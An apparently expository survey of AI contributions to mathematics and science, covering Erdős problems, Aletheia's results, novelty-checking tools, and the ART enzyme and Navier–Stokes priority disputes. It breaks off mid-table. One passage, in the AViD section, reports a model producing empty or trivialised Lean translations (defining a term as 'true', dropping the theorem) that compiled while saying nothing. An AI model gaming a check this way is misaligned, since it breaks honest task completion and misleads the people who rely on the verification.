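A different mistake followed at Christmas. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price had been giving batches of open problems to GPT-5.2. Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 and wrote that, as far as they knew, it was the first time a language model had resolved an Erdős problem by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed to the 1977 paper. In October, people had described a search as a proof, but this time the model had produced an argument and its users had missed the earlier one. Barreto, who had now made this mistake twice, asked everyone on the site to search the literature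 more carefully.

### From 700 problems to four new answers

Google DeepMind's Aletheia study was a more systematic attempt. Aletheia has separate components that write, check and revise a solution, and it repeats these steps until the solution passes the check or the attempts run out. From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran it on the 700 problems the website then listed as open.

| Stage | Number |
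|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia returned as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |

The 50 answers ruled out at the last stage were mathematically valid, but they answered readings of the questions that Erdős did not intend, and these were often trivial. Aletheia did not have the website's definitions of technical terms, so it often chose the wrong definition. The website had copied problem 75 accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but Erdős had misstated it there. Checking a proof in Lean would not have exposed the error, because Lean checks a proof only against the statement it is given.

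These figures don't give a success rate for proving theorems. The 13 include answers that Aletheia looked up, and *From Solvers to Research* points out that nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open. The mathematicians also didn't assess the other 488 problems, so Aletheia's checker may have rejected some correct proofs. The marking also involved judgement. Of the five mathematicians who read Aletheia's first proof for problem 1051, four accepted it and one rejected a step as too loose, and they still disagreed after discussing it.

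The last and most laborious stage was checking whether the answers addressed the intended questions and whether anyone had already published them. At one point the team counted nine new solutions. The first version of the paper, in January 2026, listed five as apparently new and eight as already in the literature, a split that *From Solvers to Research* still repeats. The third version, on 5 February, listed four as apparently new and nine as already in the literature. The count of new solutions fell because people kept finding earlier sources, not because any of the solutions had turned out to be mathematically wrong.

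| What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|
| Gave a full answer with no known precedent | 652, 1051 |
| Answered one part of a question, with no known precedent | 654, 1040 |
| Worked out an answer that people later found elsewhere | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Found that a published result already gave the answer | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

The team's experts thought that none of the four new answers merited a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of student exercises. The answer to problem 652 follows immediately from published results. The most substantial of the four is problem 1051, on whether a certain infinite sum of fractions must be irrational if the denominators grow fast enough. Aletheia's proof uses a classical criterion, but no earlier human argument seems to have directly inspired the proof. Mathematicians working with AI later extended it into a full paper.

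Feng and colleagues also gave the 13 problems to Gemini Deep Think, which used the same underlying model as Aletheia and about twice as much computing per problem. It solved eight. Aletheia had found the answers to four of the other five in the literature, so its advantage may have been mainly in searching. The comparison favours Aletheia, though, because the researchers had chosen problems on which it succeeded.

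### Subconscious plagiarism

Aletheia worked out four answers that people later found in earlier sources. Its logs contained no sign that it had opened those sources, but logs can't show what a model absorbed in training, so the "subconscious plagiarism" that Feng and colleagues warn of remains possible. It is much more likely for some of the four problems than for others.

Problem 935 is the best evidence that Aletheia worked independently. After the paper appeared, Wouter van Doorn, a regular on the website, noticed that the question was almost identical to part of problem 367. He had posted the same construction under that problem on 20 November 2025. Aletheia had not opened that page, and its model's training data ended before he posted the construction, so it could not have copied him. Both could still have drawn on an older source.

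Problem 1089 is much more suspicious. Let g be the smallest number such that any g points in *d*-dimensional space have at least *n* different distances between them. Erdős asked whether g divided by *d*^(*n*−1) approaches a limit as *d* grows. For *n* of at least 2, Aletheia showed that

C(*d* + 1, *n* − 1) + 1 ≤ g ≤ C(*d* + *n* − 1, *n* − 1) + 1,

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Divide either side by *d*^(*n*−1) and it approaches 1/(*n* − 1)!, so that is the limit. For the lower bound, Aletheia used points with *n* − 1 coordinates equal to one and the rest equal to zero, which have at most *n* − 1 distances between them. It took the upper bound from a 1983 paper by Eiichi Bannai, Etsuko Bannai and Stanton, and cited it.

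The two Bannais had already settled the problem in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper. The paper's 1983 sequel appears many times in Aletheia's log, but nothing there indicates that Aletheia opened the 1981 paper. Under the team's definition, this is an independent rediscovery, but Feng and colleagues call it a very likely case of subconscious plagiarism.

For problem 397, a question from 1980, the source was outside the research literature, where a mathematician searching journals would never have come across it. Aletheia found a short counterexample, and GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's proof system Aristotle later found the same one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) identifies the problem with one from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The AI systems may have found the same counterexample because it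 was easy, or because both models had absorbed a solution to the test problem. Researchers can't tell which from the logs, and as the tests of training-data attribution showed, they often fail to trace an output to its sources even when they have the training text.

### What a failed search can establish

A search can miss an earlier solution, so the number of answers without a known precedent is only an upper bound on the number of new ones. Feng and colleagues think it plausible that people had already found all the remaining AI solutions, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, but never published them because they seemed unimportant. In their experience, human results are rarely redundant in this way. They suggest that AI solutions to Erdős problems are redundant so often because they are too simple to have attracted attention.

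The bound applies to answers, but a proof can be new even when its conclusion is already known. An AI system's proof for problem 281 differed from the published one. For problem 659, a 2014 blog post contained essentially the same result as Aletheia's but omitted one of the cases needed for a complete answer. Counting only new conclusions would give the AI no credit for either difference.

Searches also find close relatives of a result, and someone then has to judge how much the new version adds, as with Problem 728. On 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price obtained a proof from GPT-5.2 Pro, and Barreto used Aristotle to translate it into Lean. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) describes it as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by AI alone. Tao was slightly more cautious, calling it "more or less" autonomous because the system had received feedback on a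 first attempt. Barreto and Price had also found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told a problem was unsolved, so they learned to make problems sound easier than they were.

The problem concerns whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* for which *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)!, and asks how large the gap *k* = *a* + *b* − *n* can be. The proof sets *n* = 2*m*, *b* = *m* and *a* = *m* + *k*, which reduces the question to whether

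C(*m* + *k*, *k*) divides C(2*m*, *m*).

One can check this separately for each prime *p*. Ernst Kummer proved in the nineteenth century that the number of times *p* divides C(2*m*, *m*) equals the number of carries when one adds *m* to itself in base *p*. A digit of at least *p*/2 always causes a carry, and a typical large number has many such digits. The proof then counts the exceptions to show that some *m* has enough carries for every prime at once, so the gap can be about any chosen multiple of log *n*.

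Nobody has found this exact result in earlier work, but parts of it were known and the method was not new. Published solutions to an older problem of Erdős show that, for almost all *m*, the product (*m* + 1)(*m* + 2)…(*m* + *k*) divides C(2*m*, *m*) when *k* is a sufficiently small multiple of log *m*. Since C(*m* + *k*, *k*) is that product divided by *k*!, it divides the product, so the older result already gives gaps up to a small multiple of log *n*. The AI proof extends this to every multiple. The number theorist Carl Pomerance had also used Kummer's theorem and the random-looking behaviour of digits on a closely related question, and after the AI proof appeared he extended his work to reach similar results. Barreto stresses that the AI's argument closely follows earlier human ones.

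### What the public wiki counts

As claims like these multiplied, Terence Tao set up a public wiki to record AI contributions to the Erdős problems. Its categories separate AI results by whether someone found comparable literature and, if so, when. The wiki is no longer updated. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey with Tao among its authors, gives the counts as of 30 June 2026:

| Category | Human role | Comparable literature | Different problems | Table rows |
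|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | Not significant | None found | 57 | 61 |
| AI alongside literature | Not significant | Found afterwards | 24 | 25 |
| AI building on literature | Not significant | Known beforehand | 37 | 38 |
| Human–AI collaboration | Significant | Varies | 116 | 132 |
| Literature search | Not specified | The object of the search | 77 | 84 |

The first count includes each problem once per category. The second is the number of rows in the wiki's tables, so it is higher when a problem has several entries. The wiki also recorded help with formalising proofs for 184 problems, and help with rewriting and computation for smaller numbers of problems.

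The wiki includes partial, incorrect and unverified results, and people chose what to add, so its records don't show that AI solved 57 Erdős problems alone. Adding up the columns could count a problem more than once, because it can appear in several categories. The wiki also doesn't count failed attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it.

The first two rows give a rough measure of how often a literature search succeeds after the AI has answered. If the rows do not overlap, 81 problems had no known comparable literature when the AI produced its answer, and people later found some for 24 of them, or 30%. More sources may turn up, which would move problems from the first row to the second. But "comparable" literature may contain only a similar result, as with problem 728, so the 24 were not necessarily all rediscoveries.

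### A grid of autonomy and significance

A result's place on the wiki says little about whether it mattered. The scheme that Feng and colleagues propose covers that too, by placing each result on a grid of autonomy and mathematical significance. Autonomy has three levels: H for primarily human work, C for a collaboration in which both sides contributed something essential, and A for work whose core mathematics came from AI. Significance runs from 0 to 4. They placed their own results as follows:

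| Significance | H | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: suitable for a contest or student exercise | | | Problems 652, 654 and 1040 |
| 1: new, but not enough for a research paper | | | Problem 1051 |
| 2: publishable in a research journal | Two papers | Two papers, one extending problem 1051 | A paper on "eigenweights" |
| 3: worthy of one of the top five general journals | | | |
| 4: a landmark for a generation | | | |

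The eigenweights paper calculates certain constants in arithmetic geometry. Aletheia found them using techniques from another field that were unfamiliar to the mathematicians who had posed the question. The team classed the work as autonomous because the mathematics came from Aletheia, although people wrote the final text.

The team rated its own Erdős results modestly, which makes the grid more credible than a developer's self-ratings might otherwise be. But Level 2 covers nearly everything professional mathematicians publish, from minor papers to very influential ones, so two results in the same box can differ greatly in influence.

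The treatment of inspiration is also debatable. If a conversation with a model leads a mathematician to the key idea without the model stating it, the team assigns the work to level H, even if the research would not have happened without that conversation. The counterfactual test would give the model full credit, because it measures what the mathematician could have done without AI, while the grid records who supplied the mathematics.

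### Automating the search

Experts can't check thousands of AI-generated theorems by hand for earlier sources. Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, describes AViD, an experimental system that tries to automate the check. A language model translates each theorem in a paper into Lean, and the system then runs up to four tests:

1. It tries six automatic proof procedures, each for between 10 and 30 seconds. If one succeeds, the theorem is trivial.
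2. It looks for the theorem in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
3. If Mathlib has no match, it searches two indexes, one of 9.2 million statements, mostly from preprints, and one of about 8 million from journals and textbooks. A language model judges whether any earlier statement is equivalent, more general or more specific.
4. If Mathlib does have a match, it compares the two proofs.

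For the last test, let A and B be the sets of earlier results that the two proofs use. The distance between them is

1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is 0 if the proofs use the same results and 1 if they share none. Two proofs that the square root of 2 is irrational shared 5 of 18 ingredients, giving a distance of 0.72. AViD counts anything above 0.5 as a new proof.

A theorem can get one of eight verdicts. It can be new, trivial, known in the literature, or in a grey zone because an earlier result is similar but broader or narrower. The other four verdicts are for theorems already in Mathlib: the proof is new, the proof is redundant, the comparison is inconclusive, or the system has no proof to compare. Porto's tests on real papers translated only the statements, so they never used the proof comparison.

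For those tests, Porto used papers whose authors had withdrawn them from the preprint server arXiv because someone else had already proved the result. In a detailed study of five withdrawn papers and five others, the model produced Lean code for seven. Only four of these translations were faithful, all from withdrawn papers, and AViD did not find the earlier source for any of them.

The first translations were empty files, which gave Lean no errors to reject. When Porto required some content, the model defined "congruent number", a technical term in number theory, as simply "true". After further corrections, it gave the right definition but left out the theorem. Other files contained a placeholder in a definition, or only one half of an "if and only if" statement. All of these files compiled. Lean can confirm that code is consistent, but a person still has to check that it matches the paper's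 meaning.

Gaps in the indexes were an even bigger obstacle. Twelve of the withdrawn papers named the work that had anticipated them. Porto searched for each of those works by name and found none in either index, so better matching could not have helped. Most dated from before 1991, when preprints began to move online. An offhand remark like the one that settled problem 1089 might well be missing too.

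AViD also raised false alarms. It at first matched papers with themselves, and it once marked a 2012 result as unoriginal because of a 2018 paper. Porto corrected both faults, but different ideas can still become the same code. Euclid's and Euler's proofs that there are infinitely many primes each became a single call to the same Mathlib theorem. AViD also assesses each theorem separately, so it would miss a paper whose originality lay in combining known results.

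When authors withdraw a paper, arXiv deletes its source files. Porto checked 25 papers withdrawn for duplication and found that none still had its source. Anyone who wants to build a larger test of such systems will have to save the files before the papers are withdrawn.

### Problems that experts had already tried

During 2026, AI systems began to solve Erdős problems that many people had worked on, so relevant earlier work is less likely to have been missed. Problem 1196, about collections of whole numbers in which none divides another, was an intermediate case. Price and Barreto published the solution in May with Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman and others. *LeanMarathon* (2026) credits output from GPT-5.4 Pro with suggesting the method, which uses random processes to control sums over such collections. The same paper applies it to problems 164 and 1217. The proof for problem 728 had also helped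 people solve 401 and 729, but those were close variants, and Pomerance's existing methods were closely related. For 1196, no one had previously described the connection that Tao singled out.

Adamczewski and Bloom draw the line at problems 90, 146 and 183. Problem 90 is the unit distance problem. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems, lists problem 146 under "Turán numbers of bipartite graphs". This topic concerns how many lines a network can have before it must contain a given smaller network whose points split into two groups, with lines only between the groups. Problem 183 is to find how many points a network can have if every pair of points is joined by a line in one of *k* colours and no triangle has all its sides the same colour.

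Bloom had objected to treating the website's whole list as a benchmark, but he and Adamczewski call the solutions to these three problems "a watershed moment" because all three were famous in their fields and the subject of numerous papers. Those papers reached only partial results, which also suggests that the obvious methods had not been enough, whereas there is no such evidence for a question that nobody had looked at since 1980.

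Mathematicians also received the unit distance proof very differently. In March, Feng and colleagues had written that no autonomous result they knew of came close to the standard of the top five journals. Two months later Tim Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge and the Collège de France, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of those five, "without any hesitation". By his judgement, the proof would be at level 3 in the autonomous column. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, who announced in July that he was joining OpenAI, called it "a really impressive piece of work".

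These comments appeared in a paper that OpenAI released with its announcement, before other mathematicians had much time to examine the proof. Later work building on the proof is more independent evidence. Quanta Magazine reports that four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture. The conjecture held that, for any set of numbers, either the set of sums or the set of products must grow quickly. The four found sets of real numbers for which both grow more slowly than expected. The version for whole numbers remains open.

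## Two disputed discoveries and what research records can show

A literature search can't find unpublished work. This became a practical problem in two disputes in the autumn of 2026, one about an enzyme system in viruses and the other about the equations of fluid flow. In each case, an AI company announced a discovery by a large group of agents, and a scientist responded that he had unpublished work on the same subject. Both scientists had used the company's AI tools, which raised the question of whether their work could have reached the model.

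### How Claude's agents found the repeats

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found an enzyme system in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's scientists named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. A reverse transcriptase copies RNA into DNA. In ART, the gene for this enzyme lies beside a partner gene of unknown function and an array of repeated DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the arrays hold between 3 and 21 copies of the repeat, each about 200 letters long.

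The array resembles part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. A CRISPR array stores short guide sequences that direct a cutting enzyme to its target. ART lacks the *cas* genes that CRISPR systems carry near their arrays, and nobody yet knows what ART does.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the agents worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The published accounts allow a fairly detailed reconstruction of who did what:

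| Step | Done by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the subject | People | They picked reverse transcriptases as a test case |
| Writing the brief | People | One prompt asked for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins |
| Gathering | Agents | 949 sessions, over 21.5 hours, collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme |
| Narrowing | Agents | They scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes |
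| Reporting | Agents | They filed 19 reports for people to review (accounts based on the announcement say 20) |
| Laboratory work | People | They tested whether phages use the array |

One agent planned and ran each task while a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. ART came from one of these new tasks. An agent looking through the raw sequence next to an odd enzyme noted that a repeating pattern was visible "by eye". Before reporting it, the agent counted the copies, checked them against systems already described and looked for earlier papers.

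Anthropic's scientists found in the laboratory that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. Published measurements from a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* show that these RNAs can make up as much as 8% of all the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. No one yet knows whether the enzyme is active or whether it acts on these RNAs.

The agents used 215.6 million tokens, or about 1,100 for each of the 200,000 clusters. That is probably too few to read and discuss the DNA around every enzyme, so ordinary software run by the agents must have done much of the filtering. In the preprint on the find, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue that a conventional search program detects only features its designers specified in advance, and that a person then has to look through the results for anything odd,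 which takes too long when a database holds billions of sequences. The agent that noticed the repeats went beyond running a fixed test, because the brief, as Constantin describes it, asked for new systems and did not mention repeats.

But much of ART's layout was familiar. Yoon and colleagues point out that bacteria often produce a reverse transcriptase together with a partner protein and an RNA that doesn't code for protein, from the same stretch of DNA. The unusual part was the array of repeated DNA, but biologists already have standard software for finding repeats.

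Running that software on the DNA beside all 200,000 clusters would be a useful comparison. If ART ranked near the top of the results, a routine search could have found it. The agent's judgement about which repeat was odd would deserve more credit if thousands of ordinary repeats ranked above ART.

### What transcripts and internal signals can establish

The preprint's abstract claims that session transcripts show Claude identifying ART by examining its DNA and recognising the repeats, and that this behaviour is "attributable to specific Mythos 5 internal signals that respond to repeated DNA". The agents ran on Claude Mythos 5.

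The transcripts are good evidence for the order of events. If they are complete, a reader can check which DNA the agent was looking at, whether it mentioned the repeats before or after searching the literature, and whether anyone typed a hint during the 21.5 hours. They can't show what people discussed before writing the brief, or whether earlier runs had failed and led them to change it.

A transcript is also weaker evidence of how the model reached a conclusion. A model can write that it saw a pattern "by eye" when a program had already flagged the pattern, or when something it learned in training predisposed it to find one. A reader could detect the program's role from the log, but not the influence of training.

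As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, and researchers can look for patterns in those numbers that appear when the text has a certain property, such as repeated DNA. Finding such a pattern would support the agent's description of what it did, but the pattern could be a by-product that the model doesn't use to detect repeats. To test this, researchers would suppress the pattern and check whether the model stops detecting repeats, then suppress an unrelated pattern as a control.

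Even a convincing result from that experiment wouldn't settle the dispute over ART. The signals respond to repeated DNA in general, so they could explain how a model notices an array it has never encountered. That gives us less reason to assume the model remembered ART, but doesn't rule it out. The agent still had to open that stretch of DNA and decide that repeats beside this enzyme were worth reporting, and something learned in training could have influenced either choice.

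Researchers could test the memory explanation more directly by planting artificial arrays beside other reverse transcriptases and giving agents the same brief. If agents noticed the planted arrays about as often as the real one, familiarity with ART would explain little. Researchers could also repeat the original search with a model that finished training before anyone could have given it the disputed research.

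### A biologist's matching research

Within days of the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found the pattern. He also said the team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to a New York Times story that appeared in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that the researchers say they have studied the structures since 2022.

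Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) gives more detail from Mestre's interview with CNN. Mestre's private Claude account held unpublished material, including dissertation drafts and his analyses of such systems. "It is essentially the same finding," he said, rather than just two groups working on similar proteins. He does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says he can't demonstrate that it did. He thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

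Anthropic told the New York Times that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them. If both statements are true, they rule out the two most direct routes from Mestre's account to the discovery. But the company's scientists could have brought relevant knowledge to the project without seeing any of his files, so his point about human direction remains unanswered. According to Recul, Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

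The full brief would help to settle how much direction the researchers gave the agents. An instruction like "Find new reverse transcriptase systems" leaves most of the work to the agents. They would have much less left to do if the brief directed them to read the DNA beside unusual phage enzymes, or if the harness's standing instructions listed the features of interesting systems.

Independent experts could compare the sequences in Mestre's files with Anthropic's to check whether both teams described the same family, partner gene and arrays. The dates on his files would then show how much he knew and when. Until someone makes that comparison, the claim that both teams made "the same finding" rests on his description of work that outsiders can't inspect.

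If the comparison supports Mestre, ART was not historically new in Boden's sense, though it could still have been new to Claude. However, scientists usually give priority to whoever publishes first. An agent also cannot search an unpublished dissertation, so even a thorough literature check could have missed Mestre's work.

### Whether finding a pattern is a discovery

Other biologists objected that the find was routine, regardless of who made it first. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) relays a report in *MIT Technology Review* about one biologist's widely shared post, which the head of the drug company Eli Lilly later endorsed. The post argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. The magazine concluded that the agents had helped with laboratory grunt work but had not made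 a discovery.

*AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, an article in the magazine's Japanese edition, MITテクノロジーレビュー, describes the steps that usually follow an interesting sequence. Researchers have to find out what the enzyme does, and then how to make it do something useful. ART is still at the start of this process.

Anthropic's best reply is a comparison with CRISPR, which researchers first noticed as an unusual repeat in bacterial DNA, long before it was used in gene editing. On Duede and Friedman's account, an unexplained array could count as a discovery because it reveals a gap in knowledge, as Bell Burnell's signal did. Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, called the work "genuinely intriguing", according to Recul. The comparison shows that such a find can matter, but most odd repeats do not become another CRISPR, so it is weak evidence that this one will.

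The objection is strong against the claim that Claude discovered a new gene-editing tool, because nobody has shown that ART edits anything. It is weaker against the claim that Claude noticed something nobody had described, because a pattern that is easy to see can still be new if nobody has looked where it appears.

The objection also bears on Mestre's complaint. If any competent biologist who read this DNA would have noticed the repeats, two teams searching the same kind of data could easily have found them independently, without a leak. A match in arbitrary details, such as the same unusual way of dividing the family into groups or the same mistake, would be more suspicious.

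Anthropic also claims that this kind of genome analysis could take hours instead of the weeks or months experts would need, according to *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026). That would be a large uplift even if the agents contributed no new ideas. Measuring it would require experts to attempt the same search with their usual software, and the time counted for the agents would have to include the hours people spent building the harness and reviewing the 19 reports.

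### Two proofs about fluid flow

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. If **u** is the fluid's velocity at each point, they are

∂**u**/∂t + (**u** · ∇)**u** = −∇p + ν∇²**u** + **f**, with ∇ · **u** = 0.

Here p is pressure, ν is the fluid's viscosity, and **f** is an outside force, such as stirring. The condition on the right means the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must keep doing so, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which they call blowup. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000. Under the official statement, a solution can be either a proof that smooth motion always continues when there is no outside force, or an example of breakdown, which may include a smooth force.

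On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published an example with a force. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours and that a computer checked it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputed the credit. He says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the announcement, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model. KDnuggets' *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026) also covers the dispute.

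On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof of blowup, which they produced with heavy AI assistance. The proof uses no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu they also proved blowup for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity (ν = 0). Terence Tao discussed both results that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. Both proofs have versions that a computer can check.

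### New theorems, a disputed method

The September theorem was almost certainly new to the published record, because a solution to such a famous problem is very unlikely to have been forgotten. The November theorem was also new, and it was stronger. A force of zero is a smooth force, so an example of blowup without a force also answers the question that allows one. The reverse doesn't hold, because blowup in a fluid with a force acting on it might depend on that force.

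OpenAI published the first proof, but Buckmaster could still be right about where the method came from. OpenAI's agents could also have found it themselves, even though he had it earlier. The November proof does not settle the question because it came ten weeks after OpenAI published, when Buckmaster and Alpöge could already have studied OpenAI's argument. Drafts from before 8 September would be much better evidence.

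Mathematicians would have to agree on what "the method" was before they could use such drafts. A shared decision to look for blowup, rather than prove that it never happens, would be weak evidence of a common source. A common source would be more plausible if both sides had used the same unusual construction, with the same auxiliary estimates in the same order. That source could still be the published literature, because Buckmaster had published research on fluid equations for years and a model could have learned from those papers without access to his current work.

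Information about the unpublished work could have spread in several ways. A model could have been trained on his prompts, or someone at OpenAI could have read them. Someone could also have heard the method described and put part of it into the agents' instructions. Or someone could have heard only that the problem seemed solvable and decided it was worth the cost of running 10,000 agents.

That last kind of hint contains no mathematics, but it can still be valuable. When Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve that a better Nikodym set was possible, without saying how to build it, the system found one. Similarly, a research team that heard two experts were making progress with a particular kind of blowup could use that news to decide where to direct its computing power, and the proof would contain no sign of the hint.

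OpenAI's two statements address only part of this. If its model finished training before Buckmaster typed the prompts, he could not have influenced it through that training, and if nobody at the company saw his manuscript, nobody there copied from it. Someone could still have described the approach in a conversation, but that possibility is not evidence that it happened. Both sides also have an interest in the outcome, since Alpöge works for one of OpenAI's main competitors.

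### What records can settle

In both disputes, some of the disagreement is about facts that someone could look up:

| Question | Useful records | What could remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the idea first? | Dated drafts, messages and code | Ideas that nobody wrote down |
| What did people tell the agents? | All prompts, the harness's instructions and earlier runs | What the people knew when they wrote them |
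| Which leads did people choose? | Every report and failed run, with notes on why people pursued one | Reasons that nobody recorded |
| Did the agents look up the answer? | Logs of searches and opened files | What the model had learned in training |
| Did a user's conversations enter the training data? | Training dates and an inventory of the data | Influence through text that other people wrote after hearing of the work |
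| Did someone pass on the idea? | Emails, meeting notes and testimony | Private conversations |

Research records are usually better at proving exposure to an earlier idea than at ruling it out. A prompt containing Buckmaster's construction would prove that a person had supplied it to the agents. But even thousands of transcripts without it wouldn't show whether whoever wrote the first prompt had heard about it in conversation. Dates can rule out exposure through training, because a model can't have trained on a conversation that took place after its training ended.

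Dates may be less conclusive in Mestre's case. Buckmaster's disputed prompts covered two months, but Mestre used Claude extensively while completing his doctorate, so some of his conversations may predate the end of Mythos 5's training. If they do, the question is whether Anthropic kept user conversations out of the training data, as it says it did. An auditor could search the data for distinctive sequences and phrases from his drafts. Finding none would be strong evidence against direct copying, but it would not rule out the "subconscious plagiarism" that Feng and colleagues describe.

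Someone also has to be able to read the records. If all 10,000 of OpenAI's agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked a combined 880,000 hours, or about a century. No person can check that much output. The human prompts would be far shorter, so an examiner could read them in full, then use software to search the rest for the disputed construction. In both cases, the company that made the claim holds most of the relevant logs, so letting an outside examiner see them would be much more convincing than releasing logs the company selected.

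### Separate scales for each stage

Tao had complained that developers seldom publish their prompts, and in September 2026 the journal *Nature* called for standards on describing contributions. Tian and Narayanan, who reject percentage splits between people and AI, propose a set of scales that could serve this purpose in mathematics:

| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulation (F) | A person supplies the exact problem | AI materially refines a person's broad question | AI originates the question | |
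| Solution (S) | Direct prompting | Extended exchange between people and AI | A harness or team of agents | |
| Checking the reasoning (A) | No complete check | The authors or their collaborators | An independent expert | A proof assistant such as Lean |
| Checking the computation (N) | None needed | Ordinary numerical evidence | A rigorous certificate | An independent repeat or formal check |
| Articulation (T) | AI leads the writing | Authors revise an AI draft | People lead the writing | |

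Both checking scales belong to the verification stage. Tian and Narayanan separate them because a correct calculation can support an incorrect argument. In one of their cases, Dimitris Papailiopoulos used AI agents to estimate the capacity of a communication channel that randomly deletes bits. The calculations came with rigorous certificates, but he said he did not fully understand the proof, and the agents had been auditing one another. Tian and Narayanan rated the computation N-2 and the reasoning A-0. They treat the overall claim as provisional because a result is only as secure as its weakest necessary step.

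They mark a grade with an asterisk when they have inferred it and use a dash when the available information is too thin. Applying the same rules to the disputed discoveries gives:

| Work | F | S | A | N | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ART | F-1* | S-2 | A-1* | — | T-2* |
| OpenAI's proof with a force | F-0 | S-2* | A-3 | — | — |
| Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof without a force | F-0 | — | A-3 | — | — |

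The two proofs are easy to grade for formulation because the Clay problem existed long before any of the agents. OpenAI's S-2 grade is inferred from the number of agents, since that many must have needed software to coordinate them. "Heavy AI assistance" is too vague to place the November proof on the solution scale, since it could mean long conversations, a harness or both.

ART is harder to grade. People supplied a broad objective and an agent directed it towards the repeats, which matches F-1. There is also a case for F-2, because the agent argued that the system was new before anyone had selected it for further study. Tian and Narayanan require substantial evidence about the initial framing for F-2, so the choice depends on the full brief. The checking scales were designed for proofs, so here A-1 stands for laboratory work by the preprint's own authors, and T-2 is inferred from the six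 scientists who put their names to the text. If Mestre's files contain the same arrays, they would weaken Anthropic's claim to priority but provide independent evidence that the arrays are real.

Tian and Narayanan gave F-0 to all 24 results they graded. If ART's F-1 is right, AI was more involved in choosing the question there than in any of those results, though this may partly reflect the difference between searching a database and attacking a named conjecture. They could not assign a solution grade to 11 of the 24 because the disclosures did not explain how people had used the AI, and a better scale would not supply that information.

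These grades also do not cover what the scientists are disputing. OpenAI's row would be the same whether its agents devised the method alone or someone at the company had heard it from a colleague of Buckmaster's. Tian and Narayanan acknowledge this limit, saying they aim only to describe how the work was done and leave who originated each earlier idea to ordinary scholarly attribution. They suggest that as AI produces more results, credit for being first may matter less and credit for choosing questions and explaining answers may matter more, though neither dispute is evidence that this has happened yet.

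### Interaction cards and provenance ledgers

Scales summarise a project in a few letters, so readers may want the evidence behind them. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng and colleagues propose human–AI interaction cards, which would accompany a paper and record the important exchanges between people and the model. A card for ART could be short, since people reportedly gave the agents one brief and then waited for the reports. The exact wording of that brief would be the card's most useful entry. But authors choose which exchanges go on a card, and they may leave out a remark they didn't realise was important.

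A provenance ledger avoids some of this selection by recording events as they happen. In *CreditMap*, Bansal and Gangwani built one that captures calls to language models automatically. It adds nine roles for AI contributions to an existing standard for recording where data came from, and is compatible with CRediT, the list of contributor roles that many journals use.

CreditMap links its entries so that later changes are detectable. Each entry e receives a fingerprint, or hash, calculated from its own contents and the previous fingerprint:

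hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ).

If someone alters the third entry of a hundred, its fingerprint and the 97 after it change. But a person who controls the whole ledger could recalculate them all, so the protection works best when someone else holds a copy of a recent fingerprint.

Bansal and Gangwani tested how well different records answered 250 questions about who or what had contributed to a project, for which they knew the correct answers:

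| Record available | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
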